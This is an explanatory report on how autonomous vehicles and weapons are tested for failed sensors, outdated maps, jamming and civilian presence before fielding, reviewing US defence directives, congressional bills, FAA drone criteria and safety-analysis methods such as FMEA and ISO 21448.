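# Testing autonomous systems for sensor failure, wrong maps, signal jamming and civilian presence before fielding

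## What is a degraded-operation test, and why are ordinary tests not enough?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each action. Examples include driverless taxis, uncrewed supply trucks and some weapons. In a degraded-operation test, engineers deliberately remove, corrupt or attack something the machine relies on, such as a camera, a stored map or a radio link, and record what it does next. Ordinary tests leave those inputs alone, so they only show how the machine performs when everything it depends on is working.

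The difference matters most to armed forces, which field equipment (put it into operational use) where dust and gunfire break sensors, shelling has changed the streets since the last survey, an opponent jams radio signals, and civilians still live. Civilian presence is included, although it involves no failure in the machine, because a broken sensor or a wrong map does most harm when people are close by. Anyone who wants to field an autonomous system has to decide which of these conditions to test, how to find the failure modes (the particular ways in which a system or part can fail) before they cause harm, and what to explain to the authority that gives approval.

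### A supply vehicle in a town

One example is an unarmed, uncrewed vehicle that carries supplies 4 km through a town at 5 metres per second, about the pace of a cyclist. The trip takes a little over thirteen minutes. The vehicle has a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), a satellite navigation receiver, an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation, a stored map, and a radio link to an operator who can help but does not steer.

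Mud on the camera would remove the colour and detail that help the vehicle tell a person from a post, leaving it with the lidar's outline of the object. A map made before the last bombardment would send the vehicle towards a destroyed bridge. Jamming, which drowns out radio signals, could cut off both satellite navigation and the operator. The vehicle would then have to navigate by dead reckoning, which estimates its position from its last known position and its measured motion, with an error that grows as it drives. If a child ran out from behind a parked van, the vehicle would have a second or two to detect the child, interpret the scene and brake.

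*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that Ukrainian ground robots had undertaken more than 100,000 frontline missions by 20 August 2026, and that roughly 19 of every 20 robot tasks in one brigade were logistics or evacuation. It lists broken communications, difficult terrain, mines and drones among the things that frequently destroy the robots. In November 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that one such robot had covered almost 20 km with no one steering, following a route that soldiers had scanned beforehand. Scanning the route is a sensible way to get a good map, but the robot then depends on a scan that starts to go out of date the day it is made.

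### Where a fault enters the chain

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) divides an autonomous system's operation into a chain of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The system observes by turning signals into data, and orients by combining those data with stored information, including the map, to form a picture of its surroundings. It then decides on a course of action and acts on it by moving or transmitting.

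A failed sensor affects the observing step. A wrong map affects orienting, even if every sensor works. Jamming affects observing through both navigation sensors and communications receivers, which the Department of Defense also counts as sensors. It can also affect the end of the chain, by blocking the vehicle's request for help. An unexpected civilian comes from outside the chain, but every step has to work for the vehicle to respond safely. The sensors have to detect the person, the software has to classify the shape and predict where it will go, the planner has to choose to stop, and the brakes have to stop the vehicle in the space available.

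Faults that arise early in a perception pipeline propagate through the rest of it, according to *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025). For example, *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes how a small drift in a vehicle's perceived position shifts where it places the objects it has detected, which disrupts its planning. This is why the Department of Defense warns that integrated systems can fail even if each component appeared to work fully when tested alone.

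In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian at night. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the car's perception system had detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the collision, but the software kept changing its classification among vehicle, bicycle and unknown, and the later stages never produced a reasonable plan to avoid the person. To a bystander, the car would have seemed not to detect the pedestrian at all. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) cited the crash in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, before investigators had finished their work, to show why diagnosis matters. They argue that when a machine responds wrongly, its outward behaviour does not reveal whether perception, reasoning or the selection of an action went wrong. Testers therefore also need a record of what happened inside the machine.

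### Operating conditions

A tester first needs to know the machine's operating conditions, which are the places, weather, traffic, threats and other circumstances for which an authority approves it. Car engineers call these the operational design domain. A draft United Nations rule for driverless cars would require manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The description of a military system must also include what an enemy may do.

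In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) distinguish nominal conditions, the standard environment a vehicle is meant for, from non-nominal ones. In nominal conditions, the vehicle has no defects, nobody attacks it, road markings are clear, there are no temporary construction sites and everyone else obeys the traffic rules. A town near a front line meets almost none of these conditions. Li and colleagues test only in nominal conditions and say that non-nominal ones need their own techniques, such as fault injection, in which engineers deliberately introduce a fault to see how the system responds.

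Results from Li and colleagues suggest that even a strong record in good conditions cannot stand in for tests in bad ones. Most test methods assume that a vehicle which passes a difficult test will also pass easier ones, and that a vehicle which completes a manoeuvre from its starting point would also complete it from any point along the way. Li and colleagues examined eight openly available autopilots for these two properties, and most lacked them. If a pass does not carry over reliably between versions of one manoeuvre with every sensor working, it is weak evidence about the same manoeuvre with mud on the lens. According to the Department of Defense, programmes that test only in ideal conditions, or feed components only ideal inputs, overestimate what their systems can do.

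### Fallback and silent failure

A fallback is what the system does when it detects that it cannot continue safely, such as stopping, returning or handing over to a person. Stopping requires a place where a stationary vehicle will not block an ambulance or draw fire. Returning requires a usable position estimate, and handing over requires a working radio. Jamming can disable both the radio and satellite positioning at once, so a fallback that works when a camera fails may be useless under jamming. Testers therefore have to try each fallback in the degraded state that would trigger it.

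But a system must detect a failure before it can respond, and some failures go undetected. In a silent failure, the system acts on bad information as if it were correct. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot with an out-of-date map. The map shows free floor where a pallet may now stand, and the planner proposes a shortcut. The instruction "move to the target pallet" passes its check, and the motor controller accepts the speed command because it treats the map as valid input. The robot then moves without any component having reported an error.

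It takes only a small error to cause a collision. In the formula Or uses, a vehicle at speed *v* needs a clear distance of

*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*

where *τ* is the delay between perceiving and braking, *a* is the braking deceleration and *m* is a safety margin. The warehouse robot moves at 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, so it needs 0.95 m. If an obstruction cuts the clearance it can rely on to 0.8 m, it should not proceed. With the same delay, brakes and margin, the supply vehicle at 5 m/s needs about 9.3 m. Suppose its software computes 12 m of free road and the true figure is 8 m. The vehicle will hit whatever is there, and its fault log will be empty.

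Or's definition of silent failure covers any action that is wrong for the true state of the world, and any action taken on evidence too thin to justify it, whatever the outcome. The second part is useful to testers because it catches failures that a test sheet would show as completed runs, such as a supply vehicle crossing a junction with a blinded camera and happening to meet nobody. Li and colleagues call the tester's corresponding mistake false acceptance. Their example is a car that approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it through without any adjustment, so the tester can't tell from the pass whether the car was driving well or recklessly.

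Sensor faults, map errors, radio attacks and missed pedestrians differ in how easily a machine can detect them, so a test that only disconnects components will cover only the easy cases. A machine can easily detect that a camera has gone dark, but a camera knocked two degrees out of line still produces a sharp picture. A jammed receiver can report that it has lost its signal. In spoofing, an attacker sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, and the receiver then reports a plausible position in the wrong street. A map error goes undetected until the software compares the map with what the sensors find, and a pedestrian whom the sensors miss triggers no alarm.

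### What the operator used to catch

A truck driver who sees a gap where the map shows a bridge will stop, though probably no requirements document has ever told drivers to do so. The Department of Defense observes that military planners have traditionally left many such assumptions unstated because they could rely on people to infer them. An autonomous vehicle has no driver, and often nobody else to perform what the department calls a "sanity check" on its information. Someone therefore has to write the rule about the gap, build it into the software and test it, which moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Sparrow and colleagues likewise conclude that failure modes which training and common sense used to prevent now need explicit assurance through testing.

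The US Department of Defense reports that accidents with military equipment kill several people every year, even with highly trained operators, so a machine could make many errors and still do better than people. But Sparrow and colleagues point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to share failure modes, so failures may occur across a whole force, possibly at the same moment. For example, a hundred copies of one supply vehicle may all drive into the same gap, whereas human drivers would misjudge the road in different ways.

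A human backup is only a limited safeguard. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) describes an experiment in which drivers who were doing another task responded more slowly when automated lane-keeping failed without warning, and strayed out of their lane more often. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, the safety driver in the Uber car could not prevent the crash, and the company had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. The supply vehicle's operator works remotely, over a radio link that an enemy may be jamming.

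### From simulation to operational test

Test teams can choose from four main kinds of test, and each tends to be more realistic and more expensive than the last. The new United Nations rule for driverless cars calls for a similar progression, with evidence from simulation, track testing and real-world trials (UN News, 2026).

Simulation runs the decision software in a computed world. Every programme needs it because there are too many circumstances to test by driving. The Department of Defense puts the possible combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders, threats and friendly units in the range of billions to trillions. Driving the supply vehicle's route once for each of a billion combinations would take about 25,000 years. A simulator running faster than real time can work through enormous numbers of scenarios, and it can disable any sensor at any moment without endangering anyone. But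 it cannot show that the real world behaves like the model. Engineers call the difference between the two the reality gap. For example, simulated mud on a lens reflects a programmer's assumptions about mud. Some decision software also runs properly only in real time, which removes much of the speed advantage.

Laboratory tests add real hardware. In processor-in-the-loop testing, one common type, the decision software runs on the computer it will use in the field while a simulator generates the vehicle's surroundings in real time. This shows whether the software makes decisions soon enough. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* reports that overloaded processors and memory bottlenecks can delay perception. A simulation on a large office computer may never reveal this delay. At 5 m/s, every extra tenth of a second adds half a metre to the supply vehicle's stopping distance. But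 the streets are still simulated, so laboratory tests cannot show how the vehicle brakes on wet cobbles or what the real camera captures at dusk.

In a closed-range test, the complete vehicle drives through conditions that the test team plans and controls. The team can put real mud on the lens, block a road that the map shows as open, push a dummy into the vehicle's path and repeat the run until the result is clear. It can also expose the real vehicle to simulated threats that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. A range test can show that the whole system, including the brakes, copes with a known fault. It reveals much less about faults nobody thought of, or about encounters with frightened people, who do not behave like a dummy on a rail.

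Simulation, laboratory and closed-range work mostly serve as developmental tests, which are used to find faults and check the design against its requirements. An operational test checks whether the system is fit for use by having typical users work with it in realistic conditions. For a military system, this is usually an exercise or war game. It shows whether soldiers understand the vehicle's warnings and what they do when it stops halfway along the route. Operational tests are slow and expensive, cover few circumstances, and give the tester less control. Li and colleagues rank public roads, the nearest civilian equivalent, as the least controllable setting, and an exercise may run for a week without a signal being jammed while a child is in the road.

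Test teams therefore have to trade breadth against accuracy, and the Department of Defense advises them to alternate between simulated and live tests. Large batches of simulated runs identify the conditions in which the system could either succeed or fail, and the team runs its expensive live tests there. If the live and simulated results disagree, the cause is usually a flaw in the model or its assumptions, which engineers fix before rerunning the batch. Degraded conditions probably need this cross-check more than ordinary driving does, because developers have far more recordings from working cameras on intact streets than from broken cameras among rubble.

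## What do current rules require to be tested before fielding?

In the United States, the rules depend on whether the system is armed. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets policy for weapons with autonomous functions. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to the supply vehicle. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how test agencies should run operational tests of both armed and unarmed systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) or act autonomously.

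Both documents require realistic tests, but neither lists the degraded conditions a system must survive before fielding. Each programme has to work out what a realistic test includes.

| Condition | Directive 3000.09 | Manual 5000.101 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor failure | Implied: "failure" includes malfunctions | Implied: testers must explore failure states and degraded states |
| Wrong map or stored data | Omitted as a test condition; officials must check that someone monitors data inputs after fielding | Implied: independent test data must allow for erroneous inputs |
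| Jamming and spoofing | Named, mainly in the definition of "failure" | Implied: electronic attack appears as an example of what tests cover |
| Civilian presence | Implied: "non-targets" and "collateral damage" | Omitted: the example of safety covers users, equipment and other systems |

### Realistic tests and the meaning of failure

The Department of Defense directive requires programmes to test a weapon's hardware and software until they have "sufficient confidence" in it. The weapon must work in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, keep each attack within limits of time and area that match the commander's intentions, and be robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small. A trial against a single fixed jammer would not meet the requirement for adaptive adversaries, because an opponent who finds that one jamming frequency has no effect will try another.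 The directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence. It leaves minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to later work, which the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees.

The directive's definition of "failure" includes jamming, spoofing and degraded communications, as well as malfunctions, coding errors and decoys. Because the directive repeatedly requires programmes to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, a tester can argue that a weapon has to cope with jamming. But the directive does not specify which attacks a trial must include, so a programme could test against decoys and cyber-attacks without ever jamming the satellite receiver. Minimising failure also only means reducing unintended engagements (the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack) to an acceptable level while still carrying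 out the mission, rather than to the lowest possible level.

A broken sensor counts as a malfunction, so the duty to minimise failures covers it in general terms. Maps and other stored data get less attention. The most relevant clause requires the officials who approve fielding to verify that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data inputs and use. Monitoring might catch an outdated map, but only once the weapon is in service, and only if somebody checks the map against the actual terrain.

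Stored data deserve their own test, as a recent strike shows. According to *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, American forces mistakenly hit a girls' school early in the war with Iran. Their records labelled it a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. The article does not describe the weapon as autonomous, but a weapon can pass every test of its guidance and still destroy such a building if its stored data are wrong.

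The directive covers civilians under the terms "non-targets" and "collateral damage". Its most direct protection for them applies before formal development, when the weapon may be little more than a set of drawings. At that stage, senior officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. The checklist for fielding has no matching item, and nothing in it expressly requires a programme to show that the finished weapon can tell civilians from soldiers. The checklist does require a legal review, operators who can use the weapon in line with the law of war, and tests that reflect the possible consequences of an unintended engagement.

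### Limits of time and area, and lost communications

The Department of Defense directive requires a weapon to stop or get more input from an operator if it cannot finish an attack within its limits of time and area. For example, a small armed drone might be allowed to search one square of farmland for 15 minutes. It needs only a clock to keep to the time limit, but to stay inside the square it needs an estimate of its position, which jamming can degrade. If the drone loses satellite navigation and its dead-reckoning error grows by 1 m every second, after ten minutes its true position could be 600 m from the one it has computed. It could then attack something well outside the square while its records show that it stayed inside.

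A test of the area limit proves little unless the team repeats it with satellite navigation jammed, and again with a spoofed signal. The requirement to test against realistic countermeasures implies such a trial, but no clause explicitly applies that requirement to the area limit.

The 2023 directive also has no separate clause on what a weapon should do when it loses contact with its operator. A clause in the 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing communications. The current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon keeps part of that protection, because such a weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It could finish an attack the operator had already chosen, but should not begin another.

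An autonomous weapon may keep operating without a link to its operator as long as it stays within its limits. If it can't stay within them and jamming has cut off the operator, it must stop. To check whether it does, testers would need to cut the link at several points in an attack, including just before its time limit expires.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Under the Department of Defense directive, an autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The research under secretary joins them for the first review and the acquisition under secretary for the second. A unit's operational use of a prototype counts as fielding, so the prototype needs the second review even if the programme calls it a demonstration.

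A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from the approved ones. A version meant for cities instead of open desert would probably need one, as would a version meant to face a new type of jammer. However, people could disagree about what counts as "substantially" different.

Smaller changes can still require new tests. The directive uses "operating state" for a system's status, such as searching, tracking or returning, and "state transition matrix" for a record of how the system can move from one state to another. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order extra tests for each new state, and a change to the matrix may mean repeating the operational test of the whole system. The work grows faster than the number of states because *n* states allow up to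 *n*(*n* − 1) transitions. If engineers add a jamming fallback to a six-state system late in development, the maximum rises from 30 transitions to 42, and any of the 12 added could go wrong.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, in which a panel of senior officials checks whether the testing was good enough. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or vessels and select only objects, not people, as targets, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. All of these weapons must still be tested, because the directive's testing section applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the department buys it.

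Jamming exposes a weakness in the exemption for supervised weapons, which assumes that an operator can intervene before the weapon does unacceptable damage. On a base, a cable may connect the operator to the weapon. An operator protecting a distant convoy of uncrewed trucks needs a radio link, which an attacker has good reason to jam first. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene even during a failure, and it counts jamming as a failure. Together, these definitions imply that an operator must be able to stop a supervised weapon while an enemy is jamming it. Jamming the weapon in a trial would be the convincing way to show this, but because of the exemption, no senior panel would require that trial.

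In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause covers the review and its checklists but not the separate testing section. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report waivers, and the legal database AGORA lists this requirement as enacted law under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the Pentagon must describe the weapon to the congressional defence committees, explain the reason for the waiver and state how long it expects the waiver to last. These required items do not include test results, so a committee would have to ask whether the weapon had been tested against jamming.

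### Test data that developers have not seen

The Department of Defense manual is more specific than the directive about how to test, especially about data. Developers use a training set to build an AI model and a validation set to tune it. They then share a test set with the testers to measure the finished model. The manual adds an independent test set, which has no items in common with the other sets and is kept from the developers by the testers. A developer who has seen the test data can, even unintentionally, raise a model's score without improving the vehicle.

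The independent set must represent real operations, allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and include examples unlike those in the training data. For the supply vehicle's pedestrian detector, it might include pictures of people in rain ponchos, people carrying mattresses, and streets in a town where no developer collected pictures. This requirement is also the manual's best basis for testing a muddy lens or an outdated map. A tester could include a map showing a bridge that no longer exists and check whether the planner detects the error. But the manual does not specify what kinds of error the set must include, or how many, so a programme with a hundred blurred photographs and no wrong maps could claim compliance.

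Test agencies must also define what makes a test adequate. The manual offers two possible measures, which are how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the place where the system will operate. Agencies need both, because pictures of a desert would differ greatly from a model's training data, but testers would learn very little from them about how the model would perform in a muddy town in winter.

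The manual also requires agencies to test the model together with the other components and the people who use it. They must find out how well users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves the conditions it can handle, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. For the supply vehicle, testers could jam the link during an exercise and time how long the operator takes to realise that the position on the screen has stopped updating.

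### Degraded states and retesting after change

The Department of Defense manual's section on modelling and simulation requires test organisations to combine the live system with simulated surroundings, so that they can safely explore failure states and learn how well the system works in "degraded states".

The manual also requires test organisations to check how faithfully the simulation represents the system and its surroundings. But it does not list the inputs they must degrade, or require them to repeat any degraded run on the real vehicle with a real sensor failure. A programme could arguably comply by testing only one kind of degradation, such as mud on a sensor, and only in simulation.

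The planning rules partly make up for this. Test plans must account for anything in the operating environment that could push the system outside its expected limits, and must prioritise the relevant test cases. Test organisations must also support ways to govern the system in use, such as automatic alerts and a return to an earlier software version or a safer mode. Because a safer mode is a fallback, it needs the same tests as other fallbacks.

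The manual is stronger on retesting after change. The test strategy must identify which measures of performance testers will evaluate again as the system and the threat evolve, and the manual's examples of change include new sensors and new data. The programme manager must also set criteria that trigger further operational testing after fielding. A replacement camera on the supply vehicle should clearly meet them. A new map is harder to classify, because a town under bombardment may need one every day and no agency can run a daily operational test. A workable compromise, consistent with the manual's instruction to automate as much testing as possible, is for software to replay a standard set of routes on each new map and for testers to step in only when the results change.

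The manual has no clause about bystanders. Its example of system safety is preventing accidents, mistakes or misuse that could needlessly harm users, equipment or other systems. For the supply vehicle, this covers the soldier who unloads it and the truck it might hit, but not a child who runs in front of it. A test agency can still include pedestrians because tests must represent real operations, and it should do so if the vehicle will operate in towns.

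The largest gap, stated in the manual itself, is that it does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, or to generative AI, which produces new content such as text, images or plans. The department intends to update the manual when test procedures for these methods mature. Until then, the manual might cover a supply vehicle's pedestrian detector but not its route planner, if the planner was trained by reinforcement learning. That is a poor place for coverage to end, because a perception error becomes a driving error when the planner acts on it. If the vehicle were armed, the testing section of Directive 3000.09 would still apply, but an unarmed vehicle would be subject only to the department's general test policy.

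### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The deadline fell on 3 September. It is unclear whether the department has since replaced the directive or reissued the manual, so the order's effect on testing is also unclear.

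The main argument for speed is that the threat is moving quickly. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) quoted a spokesperson for the national counter-drone task force as saying it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that innovation can make an AI policy outdated within six months, and that the policy must account for what adversaries are about to bring into battle.

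This argument is serious, particularly for jamming. If an opponent changes its jamming methods every few weeks, a weapon that spends a year in review will have passed tests against outdated attacks, and soldiers will have gone without it during that year. But the argument supports faster retesting more than it supports less testing. The 2023 directive already requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data.

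Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected within a week. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) quoted the memorandum's aims of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial or open-source AI, and doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks. Gallego argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The United States could also lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an incident there. That would give an adversary a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in haste.

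That last point is the letter's most useful one for test planning. Gallego describes an opponent who would deliberately combine jamming with civilian presence, perhaps by spoofing a weapon's position while it is near a crowd. Programmes tend to treat jamming as a threat to the mission and civilian presence as a safety matter, and they may test the two on different days. The letter contained six questions for Hegseth, about friendly fire, foreign manipulation, civilian protection and what allies had been told. None concerned faulty sensors or outdated maps. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS interviewed Gallego the following week.

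Many of the commercial and open-source models that the Pentagon might adapt are generative, and the manual excludes generative AI. The memorandum therefore encourages faster use of a technology that the department's testers have no settled procedure for testing.

A defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive's 2023 text is looser. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and it sets out how officials can approve such a weapon. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define the phrase.

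Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, told NOTUS that the update was less of a worry because the military will want its weapons to be reliable. That is a good reason to expect tests for failures that could make soldiers lose a battle, but a weaker reason to expect tests for failures that would harm only bystanders. There is also evidence that having internal rules does not ensure compliance. In an October report by a congressional watchdog, officials said that weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (described in Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

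The rewrite could widen or narrow the testing duties, depending on what counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the new directive adopted that view, target databases would come much closer to the scope of testing, including the kind of outdated record reportedly behind the school strike. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also supports updating the definitions, but without replacing them wholesale.

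### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write the review process in the Pentagon's directive into law and add criteria for testing. If the draft became law, the Pentagon could no longer change that process without Congress. The draft would also make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that weapons work in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year.

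The draft also called for a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Testers on the next programme could use these records, such as reports of vehicles nearly driving off the edge where a bridge was missing, to decide what to test.

Other provisions of the draft would require human supervision, a way to end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. A useful test would check what the fail-safe does when jamming blocks manual control. The draft, as the Arms Control Association describes it, does not specify such a test.

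The House passed its bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiators had agreed on 8 December. The research and testing part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on an alternative route for testing designated programmes, regional test hubs, test corridors for small drones, and operational autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. No heading in that part mentions the Senate committee's general rules for autonomous weapons. Those rules may appear elsewhere in the bill, or the negotiators may have dropped them.

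Regional hubs and drone corridors could help teams test degraded operation, which requires somewhere they can legally jam satellite navigation and fly an aircraft that may lose control. If such places are scarce, even teams willing to test against real jamming will use a simulated jammer.

### Legal reviews and British policy

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

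Article 36 mentions no test conditions, but a lawyer can hardly do the review it requires without test results. The law forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the lawyer needs to know how often the weapon mistakes a bus for an armoured carrier, and whether it does so more often with a damaged sensor or an old map. If the trials took place only in clear daylight with every sensor working, they support a finding of lawful use only in those conditions. A careful reviewer would write that limit into the approval. The limit then becomes part of the weapon's operating conditions, and commanders have to know when they are leaving them.

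The UK is a party to the protocol and carries out these reviews. Its Ministry of Defence also has an AI policy, Joint Service Publication 936, dated November 2024. The policy covers more than weapons, so it would apply to a British version of the supply vehicle. It is more a framework for managing risk and assurance throughout a system's life than a list of trials. A project team would still have to work out for itself that a vehicle bound for a damaged town needs a test with the wrong map.

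### The aviation failure list

Civil aviation comes closest to a list of failures that a developer must test. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has issued airworthiness criteria for individual models of delivery and inspection drone. Under these criteria, a probable failure must not cause the drone to escape its permitted area or go out of control, and the manufacturer has to demonstrate this by test. The list covers at least:

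- propulsion
- the control link
- GPS
- flight-control parts with no backup
- the control station
- any other supporting equipment that the applicant identifies

The criteria also require each failure to be tested at the critical phase of flight and with the largest number of drones that one pilot may supervise. If the drone loses its control link, it must immediately carry out a planned action, such as loitering or landing, that the manufacturer has described in the flight manual.

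Military programmes could copy this format almost directly. In one trial of the supply vehicle, the tester would switch off satellite navigation while the vehicle was in the middle of a junction. In another, the tester would cut the radio while the operator was busy with several other vehicles. Both trials are cheap to run on a closed range, and the vehicle passes if it reaches its planned fallback without leaving the permitted route.

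But the FAA wrote its criteria for airspace without an enemy. The list includes loss of GPS but not spoofing, wrong maps, or cameras that still work but give a misleading picture. The criteria protect people on the ground mainly by requiring the aircraft to stay under control and inside its area, which works for a drone at 100 m but not for a vehicle that shares the street with them.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a broader rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. Under the proposal, manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards accepted by the FAA, instead of putting each design through conventional certification. That would be quicker, but the failure tests would be only as demanding as the standards industry groups write.

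## How are failure modes found before they cause harm?

The FAA could list the failures a drone maker must test because engineers already know how small drones tend to fail. No such list exists for an autonomous truck in a bombarded town, so the developer has to produce one. Analysts find some of the failures by reasoning from the design, and people or software find others by trying to make the system fail in simulators and on test ranges.

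### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with the parts of a system and works upwards. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, set out five steps. The analysts divide the system into components and write down what each one is for. They list the ways it could fail, with the cause and effect of each, then score the risks and decide how to reduce them. A few lines of the worksheet for the supply vehicle might look like this:

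| Part | Failure mode | Effect | How the vehicle could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Mud covers the lens | People become harder to tell from posts | The image loses contrast |
| Camera | A knock turns the mount by two degrees | Objects appear in the wrong place | Camera and lidar disagree |
| Satellite receiver | It loses the signal | Position error grows | The receiver reports the loss |
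| Satellite receiver | It accepts a false signal | Position is plausible but wrong | Only by comparison with the inertial unit |
| Stored map | It shows a destroyed bridge | The planner picks an impassable route | Only if the lidar checks for a road surface |

The last column deserves the most attention, because an empty cell there means a silent failure. The effect of a failure at one level becomes a failure mode at the next level up. For example, mud on the lens blurs the image, the blurred image hides a pedestrian, and the vehicle does not brake. At each level, the analyst can ask what would stop the error from going further.

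FMEA examines single parts thoroughly but is weak on combinations of failures. Sulaman and colleagues point out that it considers only one cause of an effect at a time. A worksheet can therefore show that the vehicle survives jamming and an old map separately, without showing what happens when both occur in the same street. A list of 40 failure modes contains 780 pairs, and few teams will work through them by hand.

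### Hazards with no broken part

Harm can also occur when every component works as intended, but the method assumes that something has to fail first. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in 1999 even though its sensors, processor and code all did what their designers intended. According to slides from INCOSE, an international society of systems engineers, the sensors on the lander's legs gave false signals as the legs unfolded, and the software requirements did not mention this. Engineers had also decided to start the touchdown software early to even out the load on the processor. The software took the false signals for a landing and shut down the engines 40 m above the surface.

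A part can also fail without creating danger. A supply vehicle with a dead battery in the depot is unreliable but endangers nobody. Reliability figures for the parts are therefore a poor guide to the safety of the whole system.

Car makers have a standard for hazards of this kind, ISO 21448, which dates from 2022. It covers harm that arises because a function's specification or performance is inadequate, even though nothing has malfunctioned. For example, low sun can blind a healthy camera. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups:

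- **Known and safe:** the vehicle crosses an empty junction in daylight.
- **Known and unsafe:** the team has found that low sun hides pedestrians and has not yet fixed it.
- **Unknown and unsafe:** a man carrying a mattress crosses the road, and nobody has thought to check whether the detector recognises him.
- **Unknown and safe:** nobody has considered a street full of washing lines, but the vehicle would handle it.

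Developers can deal with known unsafe scenarios by changing the design or by excluding them from the operating conditions, such as by forbidding trips at sunset. Unknown unsafe scenarios are harder to deal with because they can't be counted directly. A team can only keep testing new scenarios and record how many prove unexpectedly unsafe. If the first thousand include twelve of these and the next thousand include one, fewer unknown unsafe scenarios probably remain, as long as the later tests were just as varied.

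ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to car cybersecurity standards. A military team that borrows its four groups of scenarios has to add enemy attacks, and an enemy will look for the unknown unsafe scenarios.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works back to its possible causes. It treats safety as a control problem, so analysts look for commands that could be dangerous whether or not a part has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method's four steps in detail.

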